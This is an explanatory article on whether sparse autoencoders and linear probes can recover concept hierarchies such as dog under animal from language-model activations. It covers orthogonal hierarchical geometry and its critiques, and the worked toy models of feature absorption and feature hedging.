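# Recovering Concept Hierarchies from Neural Activations

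## What does it mean to recover a concept hierarchy from activations?

A concept hierarchy arranges concepts from general to specific, so that spaniel falls under dog and dog under animal. Nobody builds such a hierarchy into a neural network, but networks that learn from text or images handle dogs, cats and animals well enough that they may contain something like one. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, have tried to recover it from activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They mainly use sparse autoencoders, small second networks that break activations up into candidate concepts. It is still unclear whether a sparse autoencoder can represent "animal" and "dog" separately, without "dog" taking over part of "animal" or the two being merged. People also mean different things by "hierarchy", which makes the question harder to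 answer.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. That vector is the activation. (Image models do the same for whole images or patches of them.)

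An activation has one number per neuron, but these numbers don't correspond well to single concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction across many neurons. If the vector $v$ is the direction for "animal", then the dot product of an activation with $v$ measures how strongly the activation represents "animal", and adding a multiple of $v$ to the activation should make the network's output more related to animals.

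This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every concept the network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim only becomes definite once someone specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact concept. The choice of concept mattered in one of their examples, a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers that look for one direction) reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling white stones from black, but 99% at telling "my" stones from "yours". So if a probe for "animal" fails, the network may group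 things slightly differently from the person using the probe.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole list of directions without labels. It takes in an activation $x$ and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from the list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from this standard form:

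$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first equation is the encoder. It compares the activation with one learned pattern per latent, and ReLU sets negative results to zero, so $z$ holds one non-negative number per latent. A latent fires when its number is above zero. The second equation is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is latent $i$'s decoder vector $d_i$, and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty that grows with the total amount of firing. A larger $\lambda$ therefore gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

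An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents that fire on an input. Gao and colleagues set it directly with a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. They also drop the sparsity penalty, which removes the shrinkage it tends to cause in every activation.

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are about animals. Of these, 200 are about dogs, 300 are about cats and 500 are about neither. An SAE that recovered the three concepts cleanly would have an animal latent that fires on exactly the 1,000 animal tokens, a dog latent that fires on exactly the 200 dog tokens and a cat latent that fires on exactly the 300 cat tokens. It would rebuild the activation of a dog token from some amount of $d_{\text{animal}}$ and $d_{\text{dog}}$, plus other directions that depend on the context.

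The SAE loss does not reward learning a hierarchy, because neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term refers to relations between latents. A low loss is also weak evidence of good concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no interesting structure. The sparsity term even discourages parent latents, because "animal" and "dog" firing together incur a larger penalty than one latent that represents both. This pressure causes feature absorption, in which the animal latent does not fire on some animal tokens because a more specific latent fires instead.

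### The is-a relation

A child concept stands in the is-a relation to a parent concept when every instance of the child is also an instance of the parent. Every dog is an animal, so dog is-a animal. Most studies use WordNet as their reference work, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) give a practical test: the relation holds if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation is asymmetrical, since not every animal is a dog. It is also transitive, so because a collie is a dog and a dog is an animal, a collie is an animal.

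Several other relations resemble kind-of. A wheel is part of a car, not a kind of car. WordNet has a separate test sentence for part-of ("A y has an x"), and the relation is transitive only with reservations. A house has a door and a door has a handle, but it sounds odd to say that a house has a handle. Association is looser still. ConceptNet's *en tennis (n)*, an entry in a public graph of word relations, lists tennis as a type of court game and "racquet" only as a related term.

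Is-a is hardest to distinguish from a looser general-to-specific relation, in which a narrower subject falls within a broader one. For example, a leash belongs to the subject of dogs but is not a dog. Some researchers deliberately include such pairs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis" because it is a specific aspect of the game. This is reasonable for browsing concepts, but such a hierarchy can score well while providing little evidence about is-a relations.

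Even the is-a link has several meanings. In *What is-a is and isn't*, Brachman (1983) catalogued the meanings that builders of early knowledge databases had given it, including subset, kind and resemblance to a prototype, and suggested splitting the link into its components.

Is-a relations form a graph, with concepts as nodes and an arrow from each parent to each of its children. If every concept except the topmost has exactly one parent, the graph is a tree. If concepts may have several parents but no chain of arrows leads back to its start, it is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Real concepts need a DAG because some have several parents. A dog, for example, is both a canine and a domestic animal, and neither of those includes the other. (A word can also have several parents because it names several concepts, as when ConceptNet lists tennis under "video game" and "magazine" too.) Because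 is-a is transitive, a graph with arrows from animal to dog and from dog to spaniel can omit the arrow from animal to spaniel. Turning a DAG into a tree means dropping some parents. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) turns WordNet's DAG of nouns into a tree by keeping the parents that put each word as deep as possible, which is convenient for the paper's mathematics but discards true is-a relations.

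### Three senses of "hierarchy"

"Dog sits under animal" can be a claim about latents, about directions or about words.

As a claim about latents, placing "dog" under "animal" means that the animal latent fires whenever the dog latent does. The usual measure is activation coverage, the share of the child latent's firings on which the proposed parent latent also fires. If the latents are clean and the dog latent fires on 200 tokens, the animal latent fires on all 200, so the coverage is 1. If the animal latent fires on 1,000 tokens in total, the coverage with the roles swapped is only 0.2, because the dog latent fires on just 200 of them. This difference identifies "animal" as the parent.

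The claim about directions comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, who extended the linear picture from contrasts such as male and female to concepts such as "animal" that have no natural opposite. In their account the child's direction is the parent's direction plus a refinement at right angles to it:

$$v_{\text{dog}} = v_{\text{animal}} + r_{\text{dog}}, \qquad r_{\text{dog}} \cdot v_{\text{animal}} = 0$$

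In three dimensions, for example, let $v_{\text{animal}} = (1,0,0)$, $v_{\text{dog}} = (1,1,0)$ and $v_{\text{cat}} = (1,0,1)$. All three have a dot product of 1 with $v_{\text{animal}}$, so dogs and cats register equally as animals, and moving from dog to cat changes the kind of animal without making it any less of one. Any vector can be split into a part along $v_{\text{animal}}$ and a part at right angles to it, but the condition requires the part of $v_{\text{dog}}$ or $v_{\text{cat}}$ along $v_{\text{animal}}$ to equal $v_{\text{animal}}$ exactly.

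A concept hierarchy can be a claim about words, for example that people or a dictionary call a dog a kind of animal. WordNet places both "house cat" and "big cat" under "cat", but most people think of the pet first, so a cat latent that doesn't activate on lions matches everyday usage but not WordNet. People's judgements also come in degrees. Miller and colleagues report that people confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird".

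None of these claims implies another. For example, one latent can fire whenever another does without representing a broader concept. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the language model GPT-2 small and found a latent that fires mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning". By activation coverage, it is also a perfect parent for a latent that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because it is faintly active on those tokens, even though politics is not a kind of time. The directions don't support this hierarchy either. Cao and colleagues trained a probe to detect the political latent's tokens, and the probe's direction had little in common with the time latent's decoder vector. A latent that fires often enough will appear to be the parent of unrelated latents. In another of their SAEs, one latent with no discernible meaning fires on about 20% of test tokens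 and has perfect coverage of most of the rarer, interpretable latents.

Decoder directions aren't enough to identify a parent either. A dog latent with the decoder vector $(1,1,0)$ already contains the animal part, so it can reconstruct a dog token by itself while the animal latent is inactive. The wrong parent can also align better than the right one. The SAE with the time latent has a latent for "Monday" and another that fires on "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as number prefixes. The probe direction for Monday aligns slightly better with the prefix latent's decoder vector than with the time latent's. Cao and colleagues conclude that a parent should pass both the coverage and alignment tests.

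Dictionary definitions don't constrain what a network or an SAE learns. Cao and colleagues describe how a latent for female names can fire on every female name except Lily, once another latent specialises in Lily. Whales are mammals, but a network trained on text that mentions whales mostly in connection with fish and ships could learn a "whale" direction with almost no "mammal" component.

Two concepts can pass the test on firing and sit close together in activation space without one being a kind of the other. Grandien and colleagues built hierarchies from firing patterns in SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In one hierarchy, "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it, probably because CLIP's training on captions puts things that share a word near each other. In another, "chicken" has roosters, hens and eggs as children, although an egg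 is not a kind of chicken, at least by the dictionary definition.

### Why researchers want hierarchies

One reason to recover a hierarchy is that a flat list of latents can be too long for anyone to read through. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. With a hierarchy, a person could start at "animal" and open only the branches that matter.

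The other reason is control over a whole category. Steering a model means changing its activations as it runs, for instance by adding or removing a latent's decoder vector. As Grandien and colleagues note, without a hierarchy someone who wants to steer a broad concept has to find and adjust many latents one by one. Monitoring has the same problem, and its failures are easier to miss. If an operator watches the animal latent to catch every mention of an animal, and that latent doesn't fire on dogs, the operator misses 200 of the 1,000 animal tokens without warning. For both uses, the firing sense matters most, and a tree of concept names is not much use without it.

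### Hierarchies from text

Two older families of methods infer hierarchies from text rather than from a network's activations. A topic model takes a collection of documents, usually as word counts, and outputs topics, which are probability distributions over words, along with the mixture of topics in each document. A hierarchical topic model also arranges the topics in a tree, so a broad topic about animals might sit above narrower ones about dogs and cats.

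Taxonomy induction builds a tree or graph of is-a relations among terms from a body of text, a list of terms, or both. Methods range from searching for phrases that indicate these relations, like "animals such as dogs and cats", to asking a large language model directly.

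## Do language models encode is-a relations in their activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find is-a relations in a language model's activations only if the activations contain them. Researchers have looked for these relations without SAEs, using labelled lists of parent and child concepts. Some studied the model's output layer, and others studied earlier layers. Both groups found is-a relations, but the meaning of the output-layer result is disputed.

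### Concepts as vectors at the output layer

To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The score is the dot product of the model's final activation and the token's unembedding vector, which is fixed. Adding a vector $v$ to the final activation therefore changes the score of token $y$ by $v \cdot g_y$, where $g_y$ is the unembedding vector of $y$. Park and colleagues derive their geometry from this arithmetic.

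Park and colleagues reason that adding an "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without favouring any particular animal, so the odds of "dog" against "cat" must stay the same. This requires "dog" and "cat" to have the same dot product with $v_{\text{animal}}$. In the ideal case, every animal token has the same positive dot product with the vector, and every other token has a dot product of zero. They then choose the vector's length so that the shared dot product equals the squared length. Fixing the length makes it possible to add and subtract concepts, which directions alone don't allow.

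The same requirement makes the parent vector orthogonal to the refinement. The difference $v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ contrasts dogs with all other animals. Adding $v_{\text{animal}}$ must not affect this choice among animals, so the difference has to be orthogonal to $v_{\text{animal}}$.

The argument depends on a dot product that makes independently varying concepts orthogonal, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to. Park and colleagues approximate this dot product by whitening the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting their average and rescaling them so that they spread equally in every direction.

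The three-dimensional example from before, with $v_{\text{animal}} = (1,0,0)$, $v_{\text{dog}} = (1,1,0)$ and $v_{\text{cat}} = (1,0,1)$, fits these conditions if the tokens have the vectors $g_{\text{dog}} = (1,1,-1)$, $g_{\text{cat}} = (1,-1,1)$, $g_{\text{horse}} = (1,-1,-1)$ and $g_{\text{table}} = (0,0,0)$. Adding a concept vector to the activation then changes the scores as follows:

| Vector added | "dog" | "cat" | "horse" | "table" |
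|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_{\text{animal}}$ | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| $v_{\text{dog}}$ | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| $v_{\text{cat}} - v_{\text{dog}}$ | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Sibling categories form the corners of a simplex. Two siblings, such as dog and cat, are the ends of a line segment, three form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. With three siblings, the model should be able to make one more likely without changing the relative odds of the other two. If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along it could not do this, so they have to form a triangle.

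### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested the geometry on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which gave 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They estimated a vector for each category by looking for a direction along which its words are close together and far from other words.

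They fitted the vectors on 70% of each category's words and tested them on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words, and the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored near 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero, as predicted. Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, gave similar results.

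Adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors changed the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, and those of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The reptile-mammal change has a standard deviation of 1.2, so individual pairs such as "dog" and "lizard" can still shift noticeably. Each change is a fixed dot product, the same for any text, so it describes the vocabulary vectors and not how the model behaves in a particular context.

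The test is weaker evidence about activations than it may seem, because it uses unembedding vectors, which are weights and stay the same for a word in every sentence. Park and colleagues could only use words that are single tokens, which rules out most names and compound terms. They also call the geometry of the internal layers an open question, and Lee and colleagues warn against using the theory to support claims about those layers. The cosines are also not near zero without whitening.

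Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends further. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) represented each concept by the average of its examples and found the same near-right angle at every layer, in both vision and language models. The cosine between child and parent averaged about 0.72, close to the 0.71 between dog and animal in the example above. Siblings' refinements had a cosine of about −0.30, so they point somewhat away from each other, whereas in the example they are at right angles.

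### Is the orthogonality trivial?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles and simplices would appear for almost any categories. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated objects, and got similar plots. An untrained, random unembedding matrix gave similar plots too.

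Their explanation is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, and that whitening pushes word vectors further in that direction. In 2,048 dimensions the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 0.02. Suppose, then, that all word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Pick any $N$ words and call them the parent, pick any $n$ of those and call them the child, and let each concept's vector be the average of its words. Then

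$$v_{\text{parent}} \cdot v_{\text{child}} = \frac{1}{N} = v_{\text{parent}} \cdot v_{\text{parent}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{\text{parent}} \cdot (v_{\text{child}} - v_{\text{parent}}) = 0.$$

The right angle follows from the child's words being a subset of the parent's, whatever the words mean. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with made-up categories of letters, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is also a "lant". (They write the parent as the sum of its words, which doesn't quite work. Park and colleagues' rule for the length gives the average, which does.)

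They also objected that joy and sadness came out orthogonal rather than pointing in opposite directions, as one would expect of opposites. Kiho Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that their plot didn't contain a joy vector. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, and 0.68 between sadness and the sadness-minus-joy difference, which is far from a right angle.

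Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper adds two. One replaces the true parent with a random category, which moves the cosine well away from zero. Lee and colleagues point out that this control is almost trivial. If a random vector $r$ is nearly orthogonal to the child, then $r \cdot (v_{\text{child}} - r)$ is roughly $-\lVert r \rVert^2$, which can't be zero.

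The other, more informative baseline shuffles the word vectors, which destroys their meaning but keeps the subset relation. The right angle remained, as expected from the critics' argument. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The shuffled vectors now gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. The arithmetic above gives about −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words, so the shuffled result is as expected for unrelated words. Real animal words apparently have enough in common that two different samples of them give nearly the same vector.

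One of the critics called the new controls much better in a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique, but was still concerned about what the geometry means for steering. A reader repeated the simplex test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, still claims that hierarchy is encoded as orthogonality.

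The geometry does reflect meaning, but it may not exist for the reason Park and colleagues gave. Nava and Wyart found that nouns appear near each other in Wikipedia steadily less often the farther apart they are in WordNet. They fitted a curve to this decline and built artificial word vectors from the curve alone. These vectors passed Park and colleagues' test much as Gemma's did, with cosines near zero for true parents and well away from zero for shuffled ones. The right angle was only approximate, even in this noiseless model. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't require a mechanism specific to hierarchy.

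This matters especially for is-a relations, because words also appear together for other reasons, as "dog" and "leash" do. None of these controls pairs a child concept with a closely related concept that isn't its parent, so they don't show that the geometry separates is-a relations from association.

### Decoding parents from the middle layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied activations inside the model and included names of several tokens. Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, approximates the model's own step from a child to its parent with a linear map:

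$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the last token of the child's name in a middle layer, and $o$ is the average activation over the parent's name in a later layer. They estimate $W$ from eight examples by averaging how the later activation responds to small changes in the earlier one. They fit a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy, so the step from panther to Carnivora (the order that includes cats and dogs) uses a different $W$ from the step from Carnivora to mammal. An approximate inverse of the map turns a parent's activation into a vector in the child's space. To classify a child, they pick the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

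Because the map is meant to capture the step rather than particular parents, they could test it on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They also tested whether the vectors affect the model's output by subtracting the old parent's vector from the child's activation at every layer and adding a new parent's. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. It succeeded in changing Hank Aaron's parent from baseball player to soccer player, but failed to change LeBron James's to tennis player.

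The comparison methods were a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, and the plain average of the activations of each parent's children. The SVM can't predict parents it has never seen, so Sakata and colleagues let it train on some of the test data. Linear hierarchical encoding (LHE) still did better in every domain on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Domain | Accuracy: LHE | SVM | Average | Intervention success: LHE | SVM | Average |
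|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Only some of these results are evidence about is-a relations. Cairo is part of Egypt, not a kind of Egypt, and information retrieval is a subfield of computer science. Lionel Messi is an individual soccer player, so the kind-of relation in that example is between soccer players and athletes. The organism examples are the closest to the relation between dog and animal.

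A direction that identifies a concept's parent also isn't necessarily one the model uses to name that parent. On organism examples shared by all four models in the study, decoding accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.90. Interventions to change the parent succeeded 65% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B but only 12% of the time in the larger Qwen3 14B, despite its decoding accuracy of 0.80. When Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one domain and applied it to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high but intervention success dropped sharply.

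The results were best when the reversed map used about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120. That is a small part of the space but far more than one direction. The same map covers many parent concepts, so we can't tell from its size how many directions "animal" alone would need.

Sakata and colleagues kept only the parent-child pairs that a model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the research topics at the lowest level from 4,464 to 1,959. The accuracies therefore measure how well a linear method recovers relations the model can already identify in a quiz, not how much of the hierarchy the model has learned. The activations also came from prompts that gave five worked examples and then asked for the item's higher-level label. The activations for "dog" in a story about a walk might carry less information about its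 parent.

The method placed dolphins correctly among the cetaceans but classed them as fish. The filter had kept only pairs that the model got right in the quiz, so this mistake probably lies in the linear decoding and not in the model's knowledge. The method also put the Chinese city of Leping in India but, one level up, in Eastern Asia. Each level has its own map, so answers at different levels can contradict each other.

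Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied whether models use is-a relations when they extend a new property from a category such as birds to members such as sparrows. A model could do this because a sparrow is a bird or because sparrows resemble birds. The researchers ran behavioural tests and intervened on the models' representations, and found that the two explanations aren't mutually exclusive.

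### What an unsupervised method would still have to do

These studies make it likely that language models encode many is-a relations in a form that a linear method can read. But all the methods relied on information that the researchers supplied. Park and colleagues provided the list of animal words, and Sakata and colleagues provided the parents and the level of each step. Training a sparse autoencoder uses neither, and selects directions by how well they rebuild activations.

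The geometry doesn't determine whether an SAE's parent latent stays active on examples of the child. Park and colleagues note that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap strongly and may be hard for an SAE to separate, whereas the animal vector and the refinements below it would separate cleanly. Some newer sparse dictionaries, including the one in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), build on this idea. In the three-dimensional example, an SAE can rebuild the dog activation exactly from an animal latent plus a latent for the refinement $(0,1,0)$, which keeps the parent active on dogs. It can also rebuild the activation exactly from a single dog latent that already contains the animal part.

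## Why does training for sparsity distort parent and child concepts?

An SAE can reconstruct a dog token exactly with or without its animal latent, so the sparsity penalty favours leaving that latent off, which is called feature absorption. If the SAE has too few latents to represent "animal" and "dog" separately, the reconstruction error causes a different fault, feature hedging, in which one latent mixes the two.

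### How absorption lowers the loss

Let $f_1$ be a vector of length 1 for "animal", and let $f_2$ be a vector of length 1, at right angles to $f_1$, for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A dog token then has the activation $f_1 + f_2$, and a token about any other animal has the activation $f_1$. The child direction $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, analysed a family of SAEs for this situation. Each has two latents and no offsets, and the SAEs differ only in a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

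| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Dog | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent represents its own direction. As $\delta$ grows, the dog latent's decoder vector contains more of the animal direction, and the animal latent's encoder responds less to dogs.

On a token about another animal, the animal latent fires at 1, the dog latent stays silent, and the output is $f_1$. On a dog token, the activations are

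$$z_{\text{animal}} = (f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = f_2 \cdot (f_1 + f_2) = 1,$$

and the output is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The dog latent adds exactly as much of the animal direction as the animal latent loses, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$.

The sparsity penalty does change. In the standard SAE loss, this penalty, called L1, is the sum of the activations, which is $2 - \delta$ on a dog token. That overstates the reduction somewhat, because the dog latent's decoder vector gets longer as $\delta$ grows, and longer decoder vectors allow smaller activations without making the code any simpler. Many SAEs prevent this by keeping every decoder vector at length 1. The dog latent then has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total on a dog token is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from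 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so that one animal token in five is about a dog, as in the running example. The costs are then:

| $\delta$ | Animal latent on a dog token | Dog latent on a dog token | Sum | Average L1 per input | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
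| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 0.272 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

L0 stays the same until the last row, because an animal latent that fires at 0.1 still counts as firing. Partial absorption therefore doesn't reduce a penalty on L0 alone, which drops only when the animal latent stops firing completely. An L1 penalty falls with every step towards absorption, so gradient descent, the usual training method, can reduce it by changing the weights a little at a time.

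The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers only this one family of weights, but when decoder vectors have length 1, full absorption has the lowest L1 penalty of any exact reconstruction. The activation of a dog token has length $\sqrt{2}$. A reconstruction adds up decoder vectors, each scaled by its latent's activation, so the latent activations must sum to at least $\sqrt{2}$. With full absorption, they sum to exactly $\sqrt{2}$.

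In the running example, under full absorption the animal latent fires on 800 tokens instead of 1,000. The dog latent still fires on all 200 dog tokens, and its decoder vector points along $f_1 + f_2$, the direction for "dog" in Park and colleagues' geometry. Absorption therefore damages only the parent latent. The animal latent's activation coverage of the dog latent drops from 1 to 0, so a search for parents by coverage would miss the link between them. At $\delta = 0.9$ the coverage is still 1, although the animal latent barely fires on dog tokens.

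*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a more general construction. It starts with any latent that fires on several sub-concepts and scales down the latent's encoder vector until the sub-concept with the weakest response drops below the firing threshold. A new latent then fires on that sub-concept instead. The parent latent therefore first loses the child it detects least strongly, which might be an unusual animal rather than a dog. The construction proves that absorbed patterns are possible, but it does not prove that training produces them.

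### A toy model with four features

Chanin and colleagues tested whether training produces these distortions. They made artificial activations from four features, represented by random, mutually orthogonal unit vectors in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty, trained on 100 million of these activations, recovered all four perfectly.

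The researchers then made one of the 5% features (the child) appear only with the 25% feature (the parent), keeping the child's overall frequency the same. The SAE learned the fully absorbed solution. The parent's latent had the right decoder vector but did not activate when the child was present, and the child's decoder vector contained both the parent's and the child's directions. The SAE recovered the other two features as cleanly as before. Since only the hierarchy had changed, it must have caused the absorption.

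This experiment fixed all strengths at exactly 1, but a real activation can represent "animal" strongly or weakly. Letting the parent's strength vary a little produced soft absorption (called partial absorption in the paper). With parent and child both at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at only 0.22. These numbers match the formulas above for $\delta \approx 0.78$. The child's latent always supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the child's latent already supplied enough, so the parent's latent did not fire. The same animal latent can therefore fire faintly on one dog token and not at all on another.

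Absorption can also occur without a strict is-a relation. In another variant, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent appeared alone but at 0.67 when the child was also present. A word that merely tends to accompany dogs, such as "leash", could weaken a dog latent in the same way. Absorption between two latents is therefore weak evidence that one concept is a kind of the other.

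Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, in this case an average of two per input. The data had 12 features, of which about 2.1 were present at a time, so this limit was slightly too low. The parent and child latents again showed clear absorption. When one latent covers both concepts, the SAE can use another latent for a different feature, which lowers reconstruction error.

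### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each concept. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when there are too few latents, starting with the extreme case of one latent for both parent and child. Ideally, this latent would represent "animal" and ignore the difference between dogs and other animals, but minimising reconstruction error makes it partly encode that difference.

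Let the latent's direction have length 1 and lie at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, and let the latent fire as strongly as the activation points along that direction. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on a token about another animal and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ on a dog token. With the same frequencies as before, 20% and 5% of inputs, the average error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

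Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, so the best angle is about 13 degrees. Tilting the latent this far cuts the error on a dog token from 1 to 0.55 and raises the error on other animals from 0 to 0.05. Tokens about other animals are four times as common, but squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, so the average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038.

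Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE with these frequencies. As the formula predicts, the latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger L1 penalty didn't correct the tilt, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it tilts. The tilt grows with the child's frequency. If three quarters of animal tokens were about dogs, the best angle would be about 40 degrees, close to the dog direction's 45 degrees.

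The running example also has cats, which make up 300 of the 1,000 animal tokens. In three dimensions, with animal at $(1,0,0)$, dog at $(1,1,0)$ and cat at $(1,0,1)$, the best single direction for all the animal tokens is proportional to $(1, 0.21, 0.35)$. A latent with this direction fires about a third more strongly on cats than on horses. It would steer poorly, because adding its decoder vector to an activation would favour cats and dogs over other animals, violating Park and colleagues' condition for an "animal" vector.

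Hedging needs only a correlation between the concepts. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on data where the second feature could occur without the first, but did so less often than with it. Under a weak L1 penalty, the latent still included some of the second feature. A strong penalty removed the mixture, which would have made the latent fire on additional inputs. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, regardless of the penalty. An SAE with two latents recovered the features perfectly in both cases. An SAE also has a constant offset, which behaves like a parent of every concept because it is always on. When the features were independent, the single latent was clean, but the offset contained 0.2 of the missing feature, which was also how often that feature occurred.

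No one knows how many concepts a language model represents, so the researchers couldn't count the missing latents in a real SAE. Instead, they added latents and measured how the old ones changed. They trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, another small Google model, then added 64 latents to each and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training an unextended copy on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder vector should lose that part. The hedging degree is the change in the old decoder vectors along the new latents' directions, minus the change along random directions. The researchers used decoder vectors because absorption changes only a parent latent's encoder.

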